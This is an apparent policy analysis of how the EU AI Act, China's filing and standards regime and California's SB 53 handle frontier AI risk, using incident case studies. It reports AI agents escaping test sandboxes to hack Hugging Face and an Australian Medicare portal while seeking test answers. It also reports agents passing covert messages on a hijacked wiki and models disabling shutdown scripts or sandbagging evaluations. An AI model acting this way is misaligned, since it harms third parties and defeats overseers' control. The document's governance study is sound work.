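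| 10 October | Learns that an agent running on the model has shut down part of a power grid |
| 12 October | Reports the incident |

The company never has to wait for approval. If it sends the Model Report the day before release, the AI Office has one day to read it, which is hardly enough to judge whether the filters work. But the Office could have asked for information from March onwards, because it knew from the notification that the model was coming. An official in California would have had no notice under SB 53, which doesn't cover a model of this size.

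### The powers that began in August 2026

The model rules have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Models already on the market by that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission now has four main powers over newer models.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | It must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline |
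| 92 | Evaluate a model itself or through independent experts | The access it asks for must suit the purpose of the evaluation |
| 93 | Tell a developer to comply, add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | It can demand safeguards only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern |
| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The breach must be intentional or negligent, and the developer has a right to reply |

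Under *Article 93*, the Commission can request measures from a developer, and under *Article 101* it can fine a developer for ignoring such a request, refusing access to a model, or giving misleading answers. Before the Commission requests measures, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter.

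The European Commission's evaluations could go much deeper than the tests governments have mostly relied on. Under the *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, the Commission can ask for a model's weights and source code, and for every kind of access that the developer's own staff have. It can also make the developer switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, which could otherwise show the developer which dangerous abilities were being tested and help it prepare the model for the next round.

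The same regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this if there is a threat of serious harm to health, safety or another public interest, and the evidence points at first sight to a breach. The Commission could therefore have delayed the release in the example if it had found evidence of a breach in time.

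Before imposing an ordinary fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written answer. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The maximum fine is much higher than under the American state laws. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, it would exceed €9 billion, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, it would be €60 million. For any company with a turnover below €500 million, including a laboratory with no sales, the maximum is a flat €15 million.

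Withdrawal could cost more than the fine. If the company with €2 billion in turnover made a quarter of its sales in the EU, all of them from one model, three months off the market would cost it about €125 million in revenue. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, and thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine.

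Withdrawal works much less well against open-weight models, because an order to the developer does not reach the copies that people have already downloaded.

### How the AI Office hears of a breach

Besides receiving developers' own reports, the AI Office takes tips through three channels, which it opened around the start of enforcement. One is a whistleblower tool for people who work with a developer, such as engineers, contractors and compliance staff. They can submit tips and answer follow-up questions anonymously through a secure inbox. California's special protection for whistleblowers is narrower, covering only employees whose job is to manage severe risks.

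Companies that build products on another company's model have their own complaints channel. They can use it to report a breach of any of the model rules, but they must identify themselves and give reasons, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). These requirements may deter a small business that depends on the developer it is complaining about, although the Commission promises confidentiality.

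Anyone can use the third channel, but only to complain about AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as chatbots and other finished products. It excludes complaints about the duties in Articles 53 to 55. If an AI agent broke into the computer network of a hospital that had no business relationship with the agent's developer, the hospital could report the attack to the police or a national authority. But it could not use any of the three channels to complain that the developer had neglected its duty to reduce systemic risks.

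### The first information requests

The AI Office used its new powers within weeks of gaining them. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI). Mondaq's date of 29 August cannot be right, because Borak (2026) reported the requests on the 26th in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for digital policy, which Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) dates to the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

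The Commission sent two sets of requests. The first, on safety, went to developers of the most advanced models. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), the Commission asked these developers how they stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, whether they act on the evaluators' advice, and how they monitor a model after release. The second set, on copyright and training data, went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

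Sources differ on how many companies received requests. Mondaq reports more than 30 for copyright alone. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen spoke in October of about ten companies for safety and about twenty for copyright, which roughly matches the total of more than 30 that a Commission spokesman had given in August. Recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. The Commission also sent guidance on how it expects an outside evaluation to work.

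Each letter was titled "Simple request for information". The Act lets a company decline to answer a "simple" request about some AI products, but not about general-purpose models, because under Article 91 the developer "shall supply the information requested".

The questions became more specific in the autumn, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. On 6 November the AI Office asked both companies how many such incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). But the reports didn't give the Commission a full picture, and it learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen added that the companies sometimes don't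 know what their agents are doing. Developers can only report incidents they know about, which makes their duty to monitor models all the more important.

The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and the Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. By 5 December, the Commission had announced no proceedings and no fines under the model rules.

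Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents at all, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), and any case would have to settle that question. The argument against coverage is that the Act has exemptions for research and the models were in internal tests. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that arise from development, and a test that lets a model attack strangers looks like a failure to do that. Applying the Act seems to fit the purpose of the rules better. If it did not apply, the EU's strongest duties would not cover the stage where the most serious known losses of control have happened.

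### Early penalties or dialogue

Shortly before the powers took effect, researchers and campaign groups wrote to Virkkunen and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, urging them to use the powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Touzet wanted the AI Office to concentrate on the few developers of the most capable models, and to look into biological risks and loss of control without waiting for a major incident.

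Part of the case for early enforcement is that developers decide how much to spend on safety by guessing how the Commission will react, and at first they have only the text of the Act to go on. If the Commission responds to early breaches only with friendly meetings, developers will plan for the same response to later ones. An early case would also let the courts settle open questions such as the research exemption, and it would be better to have those answers soon because models are improving fast.

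The Commission has preferred to start by talking. An official told Soares that the AI Office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with developers. During the first year, the office treated signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment in the Code. This approach has advantages for an authority with a small staff and a new law. A developer that expects help is more likely to admit to a problem early, and talks can get a safeguard changed within weeks, whereas a contested fine might spend years in court. If the Commission lost its first case because it had moved too quickly, its later threats would carry less weight. It must also consider President Trump's threats to retaliate over fines on American companies.

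In the first year, dialogue seems to have worked best with companies that were already willing to cooperate. Virkkunen said that some developers received no request in August because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months. The companies that received the copyright questions had stayed away from the informal talks, and only a formal demand was likely to get an answer from them. OpenAI and Anthropic are a harder case for supporters of dialogue, because both had signed the whole Code and both had serious incidents in testing before the Commission could fine anyone. Earlier fines would not necessarily have prevented these incidents, since Anthropic's resulted from a misconfigured test environment, not from a decision to ignore the rules.

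The Commission's tone had already hardened by September. A spokesman said it was high time for developers to get their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), and the Commission was building secure test environments to examine models itself. Touzet's window of three to six months runs from early November 2026 to early February 2027. If formal proceedings open in December or January, as Bloomberg's sources expect, they will fall within that window.

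## What does China require of AI developers?

In China, a company must test an AI service and file it with the government before opening it to the public. Officials can therefore hold back a chatbot until they are satisfied with it, whereas a developer in the EU or California can normally release a frontier model without waiting for approval.

The required tests mostly check the content of a chatbot's answers, above all political content, and barely cover the abilities that make a frontier model dangerous. Chinese officials have written about those abilities in growing detail since 2024, but mainly in guidance that nobody can enforce. In 2026 they began to turn some of this guidance into binding rules.

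### From algorithms to generative AI

The filing system grew out of three regulations. Since March 2022, companies have had to file details of their recommendation algorithms, such as the ones that choose the next video in an app, if those algorithms could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In January 2023 the CAC and two ministries extended this requirement to "deep synthesis", which includes face-swapping and voice cloning, and made providers label output that might mislead people.

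The Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023, less than nine months after the release of ChatGPT. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. The provider is responsible for what its service produces. It must use lawful training data and prevent banned content, such as calls to overthrow the socialist system. If officials inspect the service, the provider has to explain where its training data came from and how its algorithms work.

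These duties depend on a service's audience rather than the power of its model. A start-up with a small model has to file if its chatbot could influence public opinion, but a laboratory that trains the country's most capable model and uses it only internally doesn't have to, because the Measures exempt research and development that doesn't serve the public. California's SB 53 instead leaves out weak models, however many people use them, and covers some internal use of strong ones.

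### How a service gets to market

Suppose a company in Hangzhou has trained a model and wants to open a chatbot to the public.

1. The company, or an outside tester it hires, assesses the service against the official requirements.
2. It sends the results to its provincial internet office, along with its list of blocked keywords, its test questions and its rules for labelling training data.
3. The provincial office checks the documents, tries out the service and passes the case to the CAC in Beijing.
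4. The CAC completes the filing and adds the service to a public list.
5. The company displays the model's name and filing number in the product.

A business that builds an app on somebody else's filed model only has to register with the local office.

Companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services and registered 955 apps by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's (CAC) *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Four months earlier the totals were 988 and 598, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), so the CAC completed about two filings a day over that period. Few of these services can run on their own frontier model, since the UN panel counted only 35 notable models from China in 2025.

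The official "filing" works in practice more like a licence than a notice to the government, because a company that launches before the CAC has completed the filing risks an order to suspend the service.

### What the tests cover

TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, set out detailed requirements for these assessments in February 2024. It listed 31 risks. Eight are breaches of "core socialist values", such as harming the country's image or promoting terrorism, and nine are forms of discrimination. The other 14 cover commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights and inaccurate answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

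The company must write at least 2,000 test questions that cover all 31 risks. It then tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. It also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The second set includes harmless questions about Chinese history, politics and culture, so the company can't pass by making its model refuse every question about China.

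None of the 31 risks is specifically about AI helping with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, or evading control. TC260 told companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself, or be used to make weapons or malicious software, but it set no test for any of this. China's first national standards on AI security, released in 2025, still concentrated on current harms, according to *AI Safety in China #21*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore.

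The pass mark would also be too lenient for severe risks. A model can pass even if it gives 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions. That may be tolerable for biased or vulgar answers, which do most of their harm when there are many of them, but a single correct answer about how to make a pathogen spread more easily could be disastrous.

Still, the filing system could later help with severe risks. Provincial CAC staff already examine services before launch, and companies already prepare evidence for them. If the CAC added tests for dangerous biological or cyber abilities, it could apply them to every new public service without creating a new authority or procedure. But it would need staff who could judge the results, because experience in judging political content would be little help in evaluating a virology test.

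### Labels, companions and ethics reviews

Since September 2025, providers have had to put two labels on AI-generated content, one that people can see or hear and one in the file's metadata. Platforms must check the metadata and warn users about content that is, or may be, AI-generated. A mandatory national standard specifies the technical form of the labels. These rules can make fraud and disinformation harder, but they do not prevent a model from helping someone attack a power station.

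The CAC and four other agencies issued a regulation on AI companions in April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July. It bans virtual partners and virtual family members for minors. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) found that the final version was easier for companies to comply with than the draft. For instance, the draft had required a person to take over a conversation if a user seemed suicidal. The final text requires only "necessary intervention measures" and contact with a guardian or emergency contact.

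Another regulation from April 2026 may matter more for severe risk, because it applies before a product exists. The industry ministry and nine other bodies now require universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees that review AI projects before they begin. Certain high-risk projects also need expert review. But the committee normally belongs to the institution that wants to do the research. The regulation's effect will depend heavily on supporting standards, which officials were still planning when it was issued.

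China also added a clause on AI to its Cybersecurity Law in a revision that took effect on 1 January 2026. As Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* explains, the clause signals that AI matters to the government but gives developers no new duties.

| Measure | Start | Does it bind companies? | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm rules | March 2022 | Yes | Influence on public opinion |
| Deep synthesis rules | January 2023 | Yes | Fake images, voices and video |
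| Generative AI measures | August 2023 | Yes | Content, training data, filing |
| Labelling rules | September 2025 | Yes | Marking AI-generated content |
| AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | Part of a law, but adds no duties | Support for AI development and safety |
| Ethics review measures | April 2026 | Yes | Review of research projects |
| Policy on AI agents | May 2026 | Mostly guidance | Adoption and control of agents |
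| AI companion rules | July 2026 | Yes | Emotional harm, protection of minors |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | No | All AI risks, including loss of control |
| Safety standard for agents | In drafting | Yes, once in force | Agents offered to the public |

### The policy on AI agents

The May 2026 policy on AI agents names "operational loss of control" as a security risk. The Standard reports that developers are supposed to get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by an agent. They should also tell users about the decisions an agent makes by itself and leave the final decision to the user.

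These demands fit the dangers of AI agents much better than the 31 content risks do. But the policy's Chinese title calls it "implementation opinions", a type of document that ministries use to set a direction, not to create offences and fines. *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), from the state-run ECNS, calls it "guidelines". The policy's four main areas are safety, the technical foundations, a list of 19 uses that the government wants to encourage, and support for the industry. It is therefore partly a plan to spread agents through the economy quickly, and an official choosing between speed and caution could cite it in support of either.

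### How guidance becomes a duty

Chinese companies have reason to take official guidance seriously even when they can't be fined for ignoring it, because it may soon become a condition for selling their products. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is often an early step toward such a condition. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC has not rushed to issue new binding rules since 2023 and has kept its influence partly through TC260's yearly updates of the framework.

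The standard for agents shows how this can happen. The second version of the framework, in September 2025, added the principle of preventing loss of control. In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI safety, and in April it listed agents among its priorities, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. That spring it published a 90-page report that identified 11 threats from agents and proposed eight standards. By late July the national standards authority had approved work on a mandatory standard called "Basic Safety Requirements for Agent Applications".

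Alongside the framework, another cause was OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread rapidly in China in early 2026. Warnings about it came from the industry ministry's vulnerability database in February and the national cybersecurity response team in March. The Ministry of State Security then published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" for OpenClaw users, which drew over a million views on one social network. Concordia AI expected the episode to speed up the work on standards considerably.

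Chinese law forbids companies to sell products or services that fail mandatory standards. *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (宜, 2026), an article from a telecoms newspaper, reports that the CAC is in charge of the new standard. The lead drafters include the state-owned telecoms company China Mobile, a standards institute and the response team. The drafters are supposed to turn general safety principles into requirements that a laboratory can test, which regulators could then use for inspections and decisions on market access. The article mentions data leaks, agents that exceed their permissions, misuse of tools and departures from what the user intended.

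The standard will cover agents offered to the public, so it probably would not have applied to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, which were still being tested internally.

Identity codes for agents have moved even faster towards becoming mandatory. In June 2026 the market regulator announced seven national standards on how agents connect to one another, including one on identity codes, and said it would eventually make the code standards mandatory, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】智能體互聯國家標準發布，小米、快手等企業參與編制* (2026). Manufacturers will be affected sooner, because a notice from the industry ministry, which Yesky's *工信部为智能体终端立规* described in November, tells companies to give the agents on phones, tablets and wearable devices a unique code based on these standards.

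The notice also adds checks on pre-installed agents to the tests such a device must pass before it can connect to Chinese networks. To upgrade an agent on devices already in use, a company must send the ministry a plan and later a report, and experts must assess the upgrade before the full service begins. This amounts to government approval of a software update, which no American or European rule for frontier models requires. But the checks cover compatibility, fraud, permissions and data security, so an agent that is good at hacking hospitals could still pass them all.

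### The framework's three versions

TC260 released the first version of the framework in September 2024, under the CAC's guidance. TC260 wrote that it could not rule out a future AI acquiring resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power, and so competing with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, read the 2025 version as a roadmap for standards and a sign of growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

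The same version introduced five levels of risk, from "low" to "extremely serious". An application's level depends on its purpose, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. TC260 was already seeking experts to help write a national standard for grading AI applications, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Regulators could use such grades to reserve the heaviest duties for the most dangerous systems, which the filing rules don't do.

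The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), appeared on 14 September 2026, and much of what it covers had already happened. The committee cites reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, deliberately did badly in evaluations, or broke out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores. It also warns that AI is beginning to improve itself, and that the speed and direction of progress might escape human control. An appendix covers managing risks from agents.

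TC260 openly acknowledges that developers have little control over an open-weight model after release, although China's leading developers release such models. It also objects to the opacity of closed models, whose safeguards outsiders can hardly check.

No company has to follow the framework. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, described it as a benchmark that regulators may use when they supervise products. The framework calls promoting innovation the "first priority" of AI governance, so a company that prioritizes a launch over a safeguard can find some support in it.

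### How seriously officials take loss of control

Senior officials now talk publicly about losing control of AI. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems, a description that closely matches the break-in at Hugging Face.

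The strongest language came in November from Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. Its essay on the global governance of AI, *关注人工智能* (青原, 2026), says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and could even threaten human survival. Qiushi exists to explain the party's thinking to its own officials, so its editors are unlikely to have published such a passage by accident.

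These statements may mean less than they seem to. The Qiushi essay mostly recommends international cooperation and proposes no limit on Chinese developers. Some of the warnings also serve as criticism of the United States. In July, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟, 2026), a commentary on Qiushi's website, presented the break-in as proof that America's market-led approach pays too little attention to safety. In late 2025, a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

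But China has also put the same risks into technical guidance for its own companies, which it would have little reason to do if it wanted only to embarrass its rival. Chinese officials seem to have accepted the warning and put it on their agenda. They have done much less to require developers to address the risks.

### Plans for a national AI law

China has no comprehensive AI law. On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the economic planning agency, promised to speed up work on one and on safety standards covering the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Developers would get transition periods and room to experiment under supervision. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI* reported that developers would also have to manage risks better and be open about safety risks, incidents and security flaws. Neither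 outlet gave a date for a draft.

China's government has become firmer about AI legislation since mid-2025, when its legislative plans suggested no hurry. In March 2026 the justice minister promised to speed up research on AI legislation, and in May a deputy minister listed a comprehensive AI law among the year's priorities, according to Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026).

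Legal scholars have written their own drafts. A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wants developers to monitor and assess risks throughout a model's life and prevent catastrophes caused by loss of control or cascading failures. Scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law have called for safety standards for frontier technology, emergency procedures and accountability for extreme risks. A group at Nanjing University prefers a 13-page "basic law" that leaves the details to later regulations. Scholars at Zhejiang University published another proposal in October.

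Opponents of a comprehensive law argue that it would be too rigid for a technology that changes this quickly. This argument appeared in two state media articles in April 2026, one with the phrase "conditions are not ripe". Although China can write a standard much faster than the EU passed the AI Act, a law could give developers duties while they are still training and testing a model, which standards for public products do not. The Nanjing proposal would partly address the objection about rigidity, but it would postpone the hardest decisions, such as which models to cover and what counts as an acceptable risk.

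### Enforcement and what outsiders cannot see

The enforcement that the CAC publicises mostly concerns content and unfiled services. In June 2025 it announced that, in the first stage of a campaign against the misuse of AI, it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and agents, and removed about 960,000 pieces of content. The CAC can therefore act on a scale that no American state or EU body has attempted with AI. By early December 2026, however, there was no publicly reported case of a Chinese authority punishing a developer because its model could help with a weapon or evade control.

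The Interim Measures contain no fines of their own. Officials apply penalties from other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those laws have no suitable penalty, officials can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend the service. Suspension could cost a company whose business is a chatbot far more than California's maximum fine of $1 million.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how strict the filing process is. The CAC lists the 1,245 services that have completed it, but does not publish the test results or the number of applications it rejects.

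Official testing of severe risks is also hard to follow. In February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its safety benchmark. Concordia AI noted that the tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these risks, and that CAICT has usually published its results without naming the models. Without the names, customers cannot tell from the results which Chinese model is most likely to deceive its operators.

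Some of the most specific public evidence about a Chinese model came from abroad. In August 2026 Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot, bypassed the controls of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Moonshot did not respond to Reuters' questions about the incident. Chinese regulators may have dealt with it privately, as they often prefer to, but outsiders cannot tell.

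### Have the rules held Chinese companies back?

China's developers have remained competitive under these rules. *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (周, 2026), a September commentary, reports that Kimi K3 came fourth among 189 models in a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, scored 84.5 on a version of CyberGym, ahead of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos 5. The steady rise in filings also suggests the filing process is not a serious obstacle for most companies.

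The rules did hold companies back. Those that waited for the Interim Measures in 2023 before launching their chatbots lost users and revenue they might otherwise have gained. Later applicants have had to write thousands of test questions and wait for officials, which is harder for a start-up than for Alibaba. High rankings don't show that the rules had little effect, because nobody knows how well the same companies would have done without them. Skilled engineers and state support may have made up for the delays.

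The delays affected launches more than research. A company waiting for approval could keep training its next model, because the Interim Measures don't cover internal development. This probably explains much of why China has had both strict chatbot rules and rapid progress on models. China's experience is therefore weak evidence of how much rules on severe risk would burden developers, since those rules would have to apply during training and testing to do much good.

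Because Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are open-weight models, people abroad can run them without using any service the CAC has examined. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University, argue that China lacks adequate ways to assess the risks of open-source models or track their spread. They don't think such models urgently need regulation yet, but warn that a jump in capabilities could quickly change that. They propose a permanent centre to assess the models, which would pay closer attention to those that could do serious harm if misused.

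## How did the three systems handle the same incident?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. No rules in the United States, the EU or China clearly required OpenAI to report the break-in, and no authority publicly ordered the company to stop the model. American and European officials have since investigated.

### What happened and who noticed

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran them in a closed environment without internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking so it could measure their full ability. The agents got out and searched for the answers to the test, targeting Hugging Face as a possible source. Hugging Face's investigators recovered records of about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The agents spent about two and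 a half days inside the company's systems and opened five customer datasets, all of which seemed related to tests of this kind.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), an alert on 19 July led OpenAI staff to the agents' activity, and they connected it to Hugging Face the next day. By then someone had told the FBI, according to people familiar with the investigation cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. OpenAI made its part in the incident public on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

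An OpenAI team had seen earlier signs in late May, when an agent used an improvised message board and got internet access it wasn't supposed to have. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not grasp what this meant. The delay matters legally because reporting deadlines usually run from the day a company discovers an incident. California's 15-day deadline, counted from 20 July, would have ended on 4 August. If what the team saw in May had counted as discovering a loss of control, the deadline would have passed before the agents reached Hugging Face.

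Much of the public account comes from OpenAI. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation in August. But according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, OpenAI limited the investigation to 18 days of activity, and the researchers agreed not to examine how well the company had responded.

### California's reporting duty did not apply

SB 53 was the only one of the three state frontier laws in force that summer. Reports under the law go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told state legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold".

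SB 53 excludes evaluations only in its clause on models that deceive their developers, and only when the test is designed to provoke that deception, according to the text published as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). OpenAI designed its test to provoke hacking, so the exclusion did not cover it. The obstacle to applying the law was its high threshold for harm or risk. Some news reports gave a broader explanation, such as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, which said that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. A developer that relied on this reading could wrongly treat everything that happens during a test as exempt.

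According to the California State Assembly analysis, amendments to SB 53 limited some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, told Mission Local he believed that his vetoed 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in.

The emergency office replied that the legislature never intended SB 53 to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. This makes some sense, because an office that receives a report about every misbehaving agent may overlook the dangerous ones. But a threshold that leaves out a days-long attack on another company seems too high for a law meant to give officials early warning. In *Trust but Verify*, a guide to carrying out SB 53 and similar laws, Ziosi (2026) says California will need to ensure that the government receives enough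 information about serious incidents.

KQED reported that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had contacted law enforcement and other authorities about the incident. American officials then used their general investigative powers. Bonta, the California attorney general, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, began an industry-wide inquiry. CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* describes that inquiry as the first official US enforcement action on rogue agents. Iowa's attorney general led a group of 15 states, including Texas and Utah, that sought information from OpenAI.

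These inquiries seem to have produced more information than the reporting law did. In a lawsuit filed in November, Bonta alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly reported only 27 incidents. A loss of control is not necessarily a successful attack, and no court has tested the allegation. If the allegation is accurate, the public still did not know about most of the incidents four months after the break-in.

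### The EU could not yet use its powers

The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents without undue delay already applied in July. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI had signed, allows five days to report cybersecurity breaches and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. But the Commission could not enforce these rules until 12 days after OpenAI announced its part in the break-in.

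Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Soares reported that the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of small technology firms, described Europe's response as "silence".

Commission officials gave a different account on 31 July. According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, they said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them privately before going public. Anthropic had just disclosed three break-ins by its own models. The officials are better placed than Benifei to know what the Commission had heard, but they did not say how far in advance or in how much detail the companies had told them. A short call the evening before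 would fit their account, and members of the Parliament could still have learned the news from the blog.

Whether OpenAI had a legal duty to tell them depends on the AI Act's disputed exemption for research and testing. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the exemption probably covers the break-in, because the model mainly responsible was an unreleased prototype. But the European DIGITAL SME Alliance points out that GPT-5.6 Sol, another model involved, was already on sale in Europe. Sol played a smaller part. By OpenAI's account, agents running on it reproduced one of the attacks and copied some private test data into a public dataset.

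A Commission official has also argued that the Act can cover an escape from a test if the escape affects the EU market. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* cites a Euronews report for this view and notes that the exemption does not extend to tests in real-world conditions. OpenAI did not intend to run such a test, but its agents attacked a real company.

Küsters wants the Commission to settle the question with guidance or a dedicated reporting channel, and suggests aviation as a model. In aviation, independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. The same approach would suit frontier models, since developers run their most demanding tests before release.

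A related case shows how uncertain the deadlines are. In the spring, OpenAI agents took over a disused German wiki and used it to pass messages to one another, leaving about 18,000 posts. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September, only after Reuters had reported it. Nolan (2026) writes that unnamed employees admitted they had known for weeks. OpenAI filed an incident report with the Commission, but a spokesperson would not say when it had arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported without undue delay. The agents had stolen nothing and done no measurable harm, so it is unclear whether any of the Code's deadlines applied.

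Of its new powers, the Commission had publicly used only the power to ask for information by early December.

### China treated it as a foreign warning

Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face is a Chinese company, so Chinese regulators had no domestic developer to investigate. They responded with the warnings about escaping models that the previous section describes. According to The Standard, state security minister Chen Yixin also wrote in September that advanced American models could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure, and called for stronger AI security.

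If a laboratory in Hangzhou had the same accident with an unreleased model, the CAC would have no filing to withhold, because internal research doesn't require one. Officials might be able to act under general cybersecurity law, since the agents had broken into someone else's network. If the laboratory also ran a public chatbot, threatening to suspend it would give officials a lot of influence over the company. They could probably get answers quickly, but they wouldn't have to tell the public.

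The closest real case is Kimi K3's escape from a British test environment, which the public learned about from researchers in Britain. Anthropic has proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, but China has not taken up that idea.

### Australia learned 84 days late

Most countries have no frontier developer, and Australia's experience shows that they may hear little about incidents. In June 2026, OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research public spending on medicines. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. The government said the agent had not accessed any personal information.

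The dates come mainly from documents tabled in parliament and set out in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent breaks into the portal |
| 24 July | Australia's cyber agency comments on the Hugging Face case |
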